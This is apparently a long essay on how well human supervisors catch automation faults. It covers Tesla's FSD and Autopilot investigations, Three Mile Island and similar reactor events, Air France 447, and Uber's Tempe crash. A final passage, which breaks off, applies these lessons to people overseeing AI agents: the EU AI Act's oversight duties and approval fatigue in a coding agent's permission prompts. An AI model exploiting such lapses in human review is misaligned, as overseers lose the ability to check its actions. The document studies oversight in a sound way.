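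The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA suspects that it has not heard of every crash, because Tesla described gaps in its data labelling.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 with four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Transport Topics, this step could provide the basis for seeking a recall. Nine crashes among so many vehicles do not show how often the software fails, and NHTSA has not yet concluded that the software is defective.

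A driver watching the road can see fog or glare but not how it affects the cameras. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to step in.

That uncertainty uses up time even when a driver is paying attention. Suppose a car at 65 mph approaches a stopped vehicle, and its software normally brakes at a comfortable 0.3 g, starting about 470 feet away. A driver who expects this has no reason to worry before then. Full braking at 0.92 g takes about 154 feet, so the driver has roughly 3.3 seconds to notice that the car is not slowing, decide to take over and brake. If fog hides the stopped vehicle until it is 300 feet away, the driver has only about 1.5 seconds. A person driving by hand would probably start braking as soon as the vehicle appeared,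 without waiting to see what the car did.

NHTSA's letter breaks the machine's part of the delay into stages. It asks Tesla how long passes

- between the moment something obscures the view and the moment the system recognises it
- between recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- between first detection and an alert to the driver
- between the alert and disengagement.

Every second spent on the first and third of these leaves a driver who relies on alerts one second less to respond. The letter also asks for Tesla's data on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene, so NHTSA should be able to compare the time drivers have with the time they need.

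NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether the company tested the effect on drivers. Without a chime, only drivers who look at the screen will notice the message, but those looking elsewhere need the warning most. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, such as too many false alarms. NHTSA has asked for counts of correct, false and missed detections, which would show how Tesla balanced these risks.

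The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they were accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when visibility drops. Tesla has said it developed "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA asked which cars have it and whether it would have helped in the nine crashes.

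Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash and the list of alerts that drivers see. The extension did not cover the questions about the delays, the missing chime or drivers' reaction times. News outlets had reported no recall or other outcome by early December 2026.

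### Minutes in the air and hours at the reactor

The drivers had seconds to react, the crew of flight 447 had one to two minutes before recovery became doubtful, and the operators at Three Mile Island had more than an hour before water no longer fully covered the core. The reactor operators had the most time and still failed to catch the fault, which suggests that having more time is not enough by itself.

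The supervisors failed because understanding a fault, unlike moving a foot to a brake, has no typical duration. More time may help someone who has no explanation, but someone with a wrong explanation can keep fitting new evidence into it. The reactor operators attributed a hot drain pipe to heat left over from a brief release of steam, and waiting did not correct their mistake. The inequality still describes what happened, since understanding took longer than the time available, but a designer could not have looked up how long understanding would take in a table of reaction times.

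A supervisor can also shorten the time budget by acting on a mistaken belief. When the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water, they left less time before the core would be damaged. The flying pilot on flight 447 turned a problem that needed small corrections into one that needed an immediate and drastic correction. A driver who does nothing leaves the time budget unchanged unless the car speeds up, as the Teslas did at Culver City and Mountain View.

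The help a supervisor needs therefore depends on how much time there is. With 2 or 3 seconds, the car has to brake by itself if the driver does not, because even a prompt alert reaches some people too late. With an hour, a louder alarm would help the crew less than an instrument that shows the valve's real position or a colleague who has not yet settled on an explanation. The pilots of Flight 447 had more time than the driver but less than the crew. They had enough to set a pitch and thrust they already knew, but hardly enough to work out the failure from a list of its consequences.

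## When supervisors caught the same faults

Investigators mostly study faults that supervisors missed. When an operator closes a valve in time, or a driver steers a car back into its lane, there may be only a short internal report or no record at all. The accidents therefore show how supervision can fail but not how often it does.

Suppose a certain fault has led to four accidents. If it occurred eight times in all, supervisors may have caught half of the cases. If it occurred 4,000 times, they may have caught 99.9 percent. Some misses also do no harm, for instance because a pedestrian steps back in time. If supervisors missed the fault in another 400 of the 4,000 cases and got away with it, they caught only 89.9 percent, and there were still four accidents. Working out

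catch rate = faults caught ÷ faults that called for human action

takes both numbers on the right, and a count of accidents gives neither. But there are records of several events in which people met the same fault, or a similar one, and coped.

### The same valve at two other reactors

On 24 September 1977, a control system at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where Derivan was shift supervisor, cut off the feedwater to one steam generator and then to both. Pressure in the cooling loop rose. The relief valve received nine signals to open and close within 40 seconds and then stuck open. Babcock & Wilcox's *Report on Depressurization Event* (1977) uses alarm printouts and chart recorders to reconstruct what followed.

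A relief valve had also stuck open on 20 August 1974 at Beznau, a Swiss plant with a Westinghouse reactor. In *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*, Ross (1979) sent American reactor owners Westinghouse's internal report on that event. Times in the table start from the first disturbance at each plant.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Beznau, 1974 |
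|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 97 percent | About 9 percent | 76 percent at the moment of shutdown |
| Emergency injection starts automatically | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Operators cut or stop it | About 4½ minutes | 6 minutes | Only after the leak had ended and the water level had recovered |
| Operators shut the block valve | About 2 hours 20 minutes | About 21 minutes | About 3 to 4 minutes |
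| Operators restore injection | About 3 hours 20 minutes | 49 minutes | Not needed |

The Davis-Besse crew initially made the same mistake as the Three Mile Island crew. They stopped the injection because the pressurizer was filling, and according to Derivan, all five licensed operators involved accepted the decision. Water in the loop then boiled and pushed the pressurizer level off the top of the scale.

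Devanney, who writes about nuclear power on his own website, describes how Derivan found the leak. About ten minutes in, Derivan noticed that the pressure had stopped falling and realised that the water was boiling, so the pressurizer could be full while the loop was losing water. Later he heard that pressure was rising in the containment building. Only a large leak could explain that, so he called for the block valve to be shut. Devanney's second-hand account puts the closure at 23 minutes, slightly later than the manufacturer's record does.

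The operators at Three Mile Island also saw pressure rise in the containment building, but they responded by turning on fans. Derivan probably caught the fault because he had already given up the idea that the loop was too full when he learned of the pressure rise at his own plant.

His crew caught a second fault much faster once they had a specific signal. A backup pump had started but was running too slowly to feed one of the steam generators, and nobody corrected this for about 13 minutes. Then a low-pressure signal for that generator alerted an operator, who took control of the pump and was feeding the generator within about a minute and a half.

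#### How much the low power helped

Davis-Besse was a new plant still working up to full power, and its turbine was off that evening because of a steam leak. Decay heat depends on how much power a reactor has been producing, so by luck the crew had very roughly a tenth as much heat boiling the water away as at Three Mile Island.

A Babcock & Wilcox engineer later wrote that fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" had the reactor been at full power, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The Three Mile Island accident suggests that this was too pessimistic for a crew that closed the valve after 21 minutes. That reactor was at nearly full power when the accident began, and water still covered its core for more than an hour. But the engineer's warning is fair for a crew that took longer.

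Low power also made the crew's other mistake less dangerous. They left the injection off for 42 minutes, and for more than half an hour of that time Derivan knew that the water had boiled. Derivan writes that they were reluctant to restart it solely because of the indicated level and their training. An operator eventually restarted a pump because the pressurizer level was falling, so the crew were still partly following the rule that had misled them even after they had diagnosed the leak.

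#### Three minutes at Beznau

Beznau is a better test of what people can do at high power. The operator there reportedly shut off the leak two to three minutes after the reactor shut down, although the recorded water levels suggest he may have done so slightly later. Westinghouse's inspectors had the time only by word of mouth, and they did not explain how he recognised the fault. A reader commenting on Devanney's article, citing the Rogovin inquiry, attributed it to a control room indicator that showed the valve's actual position. If so, the operator had information that the light at Three Mile Island did not provide.

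He also had less automatic help. Beznau's emergency injection started only when both pressure and water level in the pressurizer were low. During the leak the level was high, the same misleading reading the American operators had relied on, so injection began only after he had closed the valve and the level had dropped.

### Why the warning did not reach Three Mile Island

After the event at Davis-Besse, the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, prepared about eight hours of instruction on it. According to Devanney, the company also changed its emergency procedure, telling operators to check for a leak from the pressurizer before stopping the injection.

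Babcock & Wilcox could have passed this on to every plant with one of its reactors. Its 1 November 1977 report to Toledo Edison correctly explained that steam forming in the loop had pushed water into the pressurizer. Yet nine days later, the engineer who wrote the memo that Derivan cites still assumed that pressure and level would fall together. Some of the company's staff evidently understood such leaks, but their explanation had not reached the people who trained operators.

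Bert Dunn, a senior engineer, urged new instructions 13 months before the accident. Devanney writes that the proposal reached a manager, Bruce Karrasch, who later testified that he had thought it raised "rather routine issues". Karrasch handed it to a subordinate, and nothing came of it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also had warnings. One of its officials pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the Kemeny Commission found that the agency did not notify the utilities. James Creswell, an inspector in its Chicago office, kept raising Davis-Besse with his superiors. According to Devanney, he finally paid for his own flight to Washington and took the matter to two of the agency's commissioners only days before the accident.

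The good outcome at Davis-Besse made the event easier to dismiss. Derivan recalls that the regulator's regional office disliked the plant's official report because it did not call stopping the injection an error. The report's main author had been in the control room that night, and his training led him to believe the decision was right. Westinghouse similarly concluded that Beznau's protection systems had worked properly. American reactor owners received Westinghouse's report in September 1979, six months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

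### Thirteen flights that lost their airspeed

The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on Airbus A330s and A340s at five airlines. The conditions were much like those on flight 447. All thirteen aircraft were in cloud and turbulence, and all of their autopilots disconnected without crew action. The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, more than three times as long as the false reading on any of flight 447's displays.

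Most of these crews kept the nose near its cruise position or descended. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and five crews descended after hearing it, one of them by 3,500 feet. Every crew eventually got the autopilot and autothrust back.

They managed this without applying the written procedure, and sometimes without a correct diagnosis. Four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed, and two of those thought the angle-of-attack readings disagreed. A crew that held the aircraft steady could wait for the ice to melt without understanding the fault.

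Some crews were also lucky. Seven re-engaged an autopilot before the event was over, and in two of those cases it relied on two airspeeds that agreed but were both wrong. The BEA warned that an autopilot in this situation could make control movements unsuited to the aircraft's real speed.

The incident most like the opening seconds of flight 447 involved a Brazilian A330 whose probes iced over in 2003. It was not among the thirteen, because the BEA had no crew report. Both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose as high as 13 degrees. Over four minutes, the forces in the cockpit ranged from almost twice normal gravity to slightly below zero, enough to lift people against their belts. But the altitude varied by less than 600 feet, whereas flight 447 had climbed about 2,500 feet by the time its continuous stall warning began. A crew could therefore survive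 a violent first reaction if they reversed it soon enough.

Thirteen safe outcomes are less reassuring than they look. If each crew independently had a probability p of losing control, the probability that all thirteen would keep it is

(1 − p)¹³

The chance of a clean record in thirteen events is about 51 percent if p is one in twenty, and about 5 percent even if p is one in five. A clean record therefore doesn't show whether the risk is very small or higher than any airline would accept.

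The sample wasn't random either. The BEA chose events for which it had recorded data and a crew report, and left out several others for lack of information. Requiring a crew report excluded any accident that killed the crew, as flight 447 did. That probably removed no crashes from the sample, since the industry knew of no earlier event that had ended in a serious departure from the flight path. But the missing events could include more close calls, or many more in which the crew had no trouble.

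### Two drivers who had stepped in before

Rafaela Vasquez made a 3-second takeover of Uber's car 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe. Her phone had started streaming *The Voice* more than 20 minutes earlier. So with the same distraction at hand, she responded promptly when the car signalled that it needed her but did not respond when it gave no sign.

This fault was different because the car detected that its driving system was disengaging, whereas it did not detect that it had misjudged a pedestrian's path. One prompt takeover can't show how reliably she would have responded to other alerts, but it makes it unlikely that she was simply incapable of taking over.

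The Mountain View driver had reportedly corrected nearly the same fault more than once near the junction where he later crashed, apparently without any alert from the car. He must have been watching the road, or at least have felt the car move, and he reacted in time.

These successes may have made him less careful. A driver who has corrected a car several times can reasonably conclude that he needs to watch it at that junction, or that he can always correct it in time. Nobody can establish which he believed. His corrections also did not fix the fault, so it remained for the next trip.

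### What made a catch more likely

An explicit signal helped most when it identified the part that needed attention or the action to take. Vasquez needed only to take the wheel, and the signal about the steam generator at Davis-Besse led an operator straight to the slow pump. The autopilot alarm on the Airbuses was less specific, but it alerted the pilots that they now had to fly the aircraft. At Three Mile Island, a hundred alarms sounded without leading anyone to the valve.

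Crews that received no clear signal relied on having time to respond. An Airbus in cruise would stay close to its path with small corrections, and the reactor at Davis-Besse was producing little heat, so both crews could be confused, or even make a first mistake, without immediate harm. A car heading for a barrier at 70 mph leaves almost no time, so the Mountain View driver's earlier corrections depended heavily on his watching at the right moment.

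Supervisors did not always need experience of a fault to catch it, and having that experience did not always help. Derivan worked out the problem even though he had never seen a full pressurizer on a leaking reactor. The Mountain View driver died even though he knew about his car's fault. Experience can help people understand a problem faster, but only if they are watching.

These comparisons come from a handful of events that differed in many ways, so they cannot show how much each factor contributed. "Caught" also covers quite different outcomes. Derivan found the leak by reasoning, some of the pilots held steady until an unidentified problem went away, and two crews trusted an autopilot fed with false speeds and came to no harm. Counting all of these as successes would make supervision look more dependable than it is.

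### The records that are missing

Measuring a catch rate would require counting every occurrence of a fault, including those that ended uneventfully. For airliners, this would mean searching the data from all flights for sudden differences between airspeed readings, whether or not the crew filed a report. The recorders would also have to store enough data. In the events the BEA studied, they did not always capture the stall warning, and none kept all three airspeeds and all three angles of attack.

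A reactor operator would need a log of every time a relief valve opened, whether it closed again, and how long the crew took to act if it stayed open. It should also include the reactor's power and any action that made the leak worse, so that nobody takes a lucky escape at 9 percent power as proof that the crew could cope at 97 percent.

Cars are a harder case, because drivers often take over when they don't need to. A carmaker would have to replay each takeover in a simulation, as Volvo did with the Tempe crash, to estimate whether the car would have hit something if the driver had done nothing. It would also need the distance driven with the system on and video of the driver.

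Harmless misses are the hardest to find, since neither the driver nor the car may detect them. Uber's cars made 50,000 trips along the Tempe route, but we can't calculate how often operators missed this kind of fault, because nobody has reported how many of those trips involved someone crossing in front of the car and the software misjudging their path. Uber had logs of what its cars detected and video of where its operators were looking. By matching the two, it could have counted the harmless mistakes a car made while its operator was looking down.

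## What was changed after the accidents and whether it works

The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island was added as a remedy after an earlier valve stuck. Testing whether a remedy works requires reproducing the original fault and watching what happens, or comparing how often people miss the fault before and after the change. Both kinds of evidence are scarce here, partly because such accidents are rare and partly because several changes were usually made at once.

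### A signal from the valve itself

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required American plants to show in the control room whether their relief valves were actually open. The signal had to come from the valve's position or from flow in the pipe behind it. Many plants chose acoustic sensors, which pick up the noise of escaping steam. With such a sensor, the operators at TMI-2 could have seen within seconds that steam was still flowing after the valve lost power.

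This corrects the fault in the old light. At Beznau, an operator who reportedly had an indicator of the valve's true position caught the problem quickly, which suggests that the change helps. But this is weak evidence, since it comes from one operator at a different kind of plant. Operators can also still miss a correct light among a hundred others.

The NRC also made utilities check their control room displays and controls against what operators would have to do in an emergency. Such a review can lead a utility to move a hidden gauge or remove a useless alarm, but it helps only if the utility acts on the findings. The designers of TMI-2 had recognised that too many alarms were dangerous but never solved the problem.

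### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the accident, plants mostly had a separate emergency procedure for each kind of event, such as a broken pipe. Operators had to decide what had happened before they could pick a procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. After the accident, the industry rewrote its procedures around symptoms, which are readings that show whether water is still cooling the fuel, whatever caused the problem.

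One such reading is the subcooling margin, which measures how far the coolant is from boiling:

margin = boiling point at the present pressure − coolant temperature

After the TMI-2 accident, the NRC required an instrument that combines coolant temperature and pressure to show how close the coolant is to boiling. The crew had both readings but no instrument that combined them. At the reactor's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 647°F, so coolant at 580°F is about 67 degrees below boiling. At 1,300 pounds, water boils at about 579°F, so the same coolant can boil without getting any hotter.

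Within weeks of the accident, the NRC also told the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors that, except in a few defined conditions, operators could stop the emergency injection only if the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. An operator can follow this rule without knowing that a valve is open. At TMI-2, the water was about a minute from boiling when Frederick cut the flow, so the rule would almost certainly have required him to leave it on.

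The Air France procedure for unreliable airspeed already worked much the same way, yet apparently none of the crews in the thirteen comparison flights carried it out. With such a procedure, people don't have to find the cause, but they still have to notice the symptom and believe the procedure applies. Reactor operators usually have time to read the procedure, while pilots have to remember the first steps.

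### Practising stalls and lost airspeed

After flight 447, the BEA made 41 recommendations to aviation authorities, on subjects including pilot training, simulators and cockpit design. It wanted pilots to practise manual flying and stall recovery regularly, including at high altitude. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration required airline pilots to train in simulators for full stalls and for manual flying without reliable airspeed, and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. European airlines have had to provide comparable training since 2016. Manufacturers also rewrote the stall procedure so that pilots lower the nose first and then add thrust as needed, whereas the pilot flying flight 447 had started with full thrust.

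Accident statistics can hardly show whether this training works. All thirteen comparison crews kept control of their aircraft before the new rules, so more safe flights would be weak evidence that the training had helped.

In Landman's simulator study, most pilots lowered the nose first when they expected a stall, but not when it surprised them. An airline that announces the exercise beforehand therefore tests whether its pilots remember the manoeuvre, but not whether they would recognise the need for it. Unannounced and varied exercises should prepare pilots better, though they are harder to organise and grade.

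The BEA also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display in the cockpit, and to review the logic that made the flight director's bars reappear and the logic that stopped the stall warning at very low measured speeds. The warning could therefore stop while the aircraft was still stalling, and training can't fully make up for that.

### Tesla's five changes to Autopilot

Tesla filed its recall on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a role. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out new software. The table draws on NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla about the recall.

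| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that only the cruise control is still on | An optional setting starts Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. If the driver then overrides the steering, both functions switch off | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can switch it on or off at will |
| Autopilot works away from highways | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls, such as lights and stop signs | Drivers can still use Autopilot on these roads |
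| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the sensitivity and the period measured |
| Drivers stop supervising | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the centre screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

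The single-pull setting is the cleverest of the five changes because the car slows noticeably after an accidental override, so the driver can notice the mode change without looking at the screen. But drivers have to select the setting in a menu, and those most likely to confuse the modes probably won't look for it. NHTSA's testers also found that they could change the setting while driving.

Tesla distributed the software quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), about 90 percent of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had it by the end of March 2024, and 98.8 percent by the end of 2025. Few recalls that require a workshop visit could match this. But these figures are for installations, so a car counts as fixed even if its single-pull setting is switched off.

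### Whether the recall was enough

On 25 April 2024, just over four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a formal query into it. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites as reasons the crashes of updated cars, the results of early tests, and the fact that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in Teslas that already had the new software. In nine, the front of the car hit something in its path. In six, the car lost traction, and in five, the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident. All three types had appeared in the agency's earlier review of 956 crashes.

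These crashes prove that the recall did not eliminate the problem, but they can't show whether it reduced it. For that, NHTSA would need to compare

crashes ÷ miles driven with Autopilot

before and after the update. The agency asked Tesla for the mileage week by week, separated by whether the car had the new software. Even with perfect mileage figures, 20 crashes would give only a rough answer. If crashes happen at random, a count of 20 is compatible with a true average anywhere between about 12 and 31. None of the five changes was aimed at slippery roads, either, so one would not expect much improvement in the six crashes where the car lost its grip. Tesla had released a separate update for those, outside the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

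At its research centre in Ohio, the agency compared cars running the old and new software with the cabin camera obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings to the driver began. A driver who covers the camera may therefore get no earlier warning than before the recall. The test was preliminary, and it does not show how much the update helps when the camera has a clear view.

Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving safety, was more critical. He argued in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that the recall did little to solve Autopilot's problems and was an attempt to pacify the regulator. The test supports his first claim, at least for covered cameras, but it can't show what Tesla intended.

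Tesla may have evidence that would partly settle whether its changes work. NHTSA asked how many warnings drivers had received, how many cars had the single-pull setting on, and whether the company had tested the changes on people or predicted how many crashes they would prevent. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla's first reply arrived on 1 July 2024. Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire reply, so there is no public version.

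The query has lasted more than two and a half years. RecallCheck's public listing, *NHTSA Investigations*, still showed it as open in April 2026, and news outlets had reported no outcome by early December.

Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a standalone feature in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). California had threatened to suspend the company's sales licence for 30 days after an administrative judge ruled on its marketing. Bloomberg's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that the state dropped the threat once Tesla had stopped using the Autopilot name there and clarified when Full Self-Driving needs supervision.

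Dropping the name may give new customers more realistic expectations. It doesn't help owners of the two million recalled cars, and Electrek points out that it also pushes owners towards Full Self-Driving, which costs $99 a month. Drivers have to supervise that system too, and in some of the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA (2026) is investigating, any warning came too late for the driver to react.

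### Cameras that watch the driver

A camera aimed at the driver's face can track attention more closely than a sensor that measures the force of a hand on the wheel. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cameras recorded lapses, but hardly anyone looked at the footage. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. They also sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act.

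With the new system, Rafaela Vasquez's 26.5-second look down on her first lap would have set off the chime and alerted her supervisor before she reached the same stretch of road again, which might have ended the trip. The chime alone would have been less dependable in the final five seconds, because several of them would have passed before it sounded.

The European Union has required new car models since July 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, to warn drivers who look away from the road for more than 6 seconds at low speeds or 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h (31 mph). Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before impact, so a warning after 3.5 seconds would have come with 2.5 seconds left. After subtracting the braking distance, she would have had about 1.4 seconds to look up, understand and start braking, which is enough time for some people but not for many. The 3.5-second limit is still a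 great improvement on the two or three minutes that Autopilot allowed in 2018 before its first warning.

The EU rule applies whether or not a driver-assistance system is on. A separate United Nations regulation, in force since September 2024 and applied in Europe, requires Level 2 systems to check that the driver remains engaged and to escalate warnings if the driver does not respond. China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard in September 2025 that would also require Level 2 cars to monitor the driver. In the United States, NHTSA has dealt with inattention mainly through investigations and recalls of particular systems.

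The NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require companies testing self-driving cars to submit safety reports, and that NHTSA judge whether their safeguards, including how they monitored their operators, were adequate. At the time, these reports were voluntary and NHTSA did not approve them. The NTSB also urged Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before granting a permit. No rule had required Uber to add its new cameras, and a less careful competitor could have left them out.

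Even a camera that tracks the eyes perfectly cannot detect what the driver is thinking about. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, told Fortune (2024) that drivers often stop paying attention once a system takes over the steering. She said a driver may face the road and still "be a million miles away in your head". Monitoring is still worthwhile despite this limit. Vasquez and the Mountain View driver appear to have been looking at phones, which a camera can detect. A camera would probably have done little for the crew of flight 447, who were looking at their instruments but misunderstood them.

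### Braking without waiting for the driver

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The NTSB describes what the company had changed by then, and the type of evidence varies from change to change.

| Change | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stay on | Avoids the Tempe collision in 17 of 20 variations, and hits the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three | Simulation by Volvo |
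| The software remembers an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk | Identifies Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact, brakes more than 4 seconds before it, and avoids the collision | Simulation by Uber |
| The software no longer holds back the brakes in an emergency, and brakes even if it can only soften the impact | No increase in false alarms | Observed in road tests at up to 25 mph |
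| Top speed of 25 mph instead of 45 | Full braking takes about 23 feet instead of 74 | Calculated from the braking rate measured at Tempe |

Volvo built its 20 variations by changing Herzberg's walking speed and angle within the range consistent with the car's videos. In each one she walked in a straight line at a steady pace. The system detected her at 164 feet, as soon as she was fully within radar range and the camera's view. The car covers that distance in about 2.5 seconds, so the simulated warning came almost at once. Real sensors might have needed longer to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle at night. But the automatic braking did not begin until 1.4 seconds before impact, so a recognition delay of up to about a second would have shortened the warning without necessarily delaying the brakes. The result therefore depends less on the assumption of perfect sensors than it might seem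 to.

Uber's simulation is weaker evidence because engineers who know exactly how their software failed can correct it for that case. The result confirms that Uber fixed the errors that killed Herzberg, but it doesn't show how the software would handle a different pedestrian doing something nobody had planned for.

Needless hard braking did not become more common when Uber removed the delay, although the company had feared it would. This finding on false alarms is valuable because it comes from real driving, but Uber tested only at low speed and on one short loop. A faster car has to react to objects further away, where its predictions are less certain, so false alarms might return at 45 mph.

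The lower speed is the most reliable of the changes because it does not depend on what the software recognises. It also helps the operator, since someone who takes 3 seconds to react needs about 133 feet to stop from 25 mph, compared with 272 feet from 45 mph. However, the company learns little about how its cars behave on faster roads.

Uber also went back to two people per car. The one in the passenger seat took notes and acted as a second observer. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, and a break was compulsory after two. According to Bainbridge, people can watch a quiet display effectively for only half an hour, a quarter of the time Uber still allowed before a break.

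If two people each looked away 34 percent of the time, as Vasquez did, and did so independently, both would be looking away about 12 percent of the time. The benefit could be larger, because a colleague's presence would probably discourage either from watching television. But a second person helps less with understanding a problem than with keeping watch, because people in the same room tend to settle on the same explanation. At Three Mile Island, a group of operators and managers all missed the open valve.

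Companies can also remove the supervisor from the car, but they still have to check that their fixes work. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its software because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 17 November, but most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in an earlier investigation happened after that date. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. Part of the pattern might come from more cars on the road or better reporting, so, as with Autopilot, NHTSA needs to know how many buses the cars met as well as how many they passed illegally.

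### Replacing the part that failed

The surest way to help a supervisor is to prevent the fault. At Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the relief valve used to open at 2,255 pounds per square inch, and the reactor shut down at 2,355. In April 1979 the NRC had owners reverse the order, so that the reactor shut down at 2,300 pounds and the valve opened only at 2,450. The valve would then seldom have to open and would have fewer chances to stick. The change probably caused some extra shutdowns. A valve that did open could still jam, so operators still needed the position signal and the block valve.

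Because of earlier icing incidents, Air France had started replacing the pitot probes on its A330s and A340s the day before flight 447 took off, and it finished within two weeks of the accident. European regulators then required these aircraft to carry at least two probes from a different manufacturer, Goodrich, whose design had a better record in ice.

Mixing probe designs also addresses a weakness in how the computers compare airspeeds. Three similar probes can ice up together in the same cloud, and the computers can reject a correct reading when the other two are wrong but agree. Probes of different designs are less likely to fail at the same moment, though they still fly through the same weather. In 2014 US regulators also began requiring manufacturers to show that new aircraft designs can measure airspeed in ice crystals, since the older certification tests had concentrated on liquid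 droplets.

Better probes can't prevent every false airspeed reading. In 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 crashed off the Dominican Republic, killing all 189 people on board. Insects had probably nested in one of its probes while it stood on the ground, and heating that melts ice faster would not have cleared the nest. Its crew also became confused by false speed readings and stalled the plane. As icing becomes rarer, fewer pilots will have dealt with a loss of airspeed outside a simulator, so those who face one will depend even more on their training.

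## How far the lessons apply to people supervising AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests the result. Other agents search websites, fill in forms or compile reports. The person who set the task is usually responsible for the outcome, which makes them a supervisor.

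Several writers have compared supervising AI agents with older kinds of supervision. Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* likens office workers who use chatbots and agents to airline pilots, whom automation turned into managers of systems. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work but asks whether the comparison is fair. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills it requires.

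These accidents alone can't show that people will miss AI agents' mistakes. A programmer reading code at a desk is in a very different position from a driver at 70 mph, so that conclusion needs evidence from people who supervise agents.

### A law that relies on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that a person can watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Under the article, the overseer should also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Organisations that use these systems must provide competent oversight, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

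These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category, but their users also rely on human review.

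Mitchell and colleagues, drawing partly on work by Ben Green (not the Marc Green who reviewed the Tempe crash), object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically comply with them. The rules require people to be vigilant even though the systems produce more material than anyone can follow.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Article 14 gives a better reason to expect oversight to work, because it also places duties on the makers, so a system that nobody can oversee would not comply. But a regulator could enforce this only by testing whether people catch the system's mistakes, and its list of abilities doesn't provide such a test.

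### What approval rates can show

Anthropic has published data on people using its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

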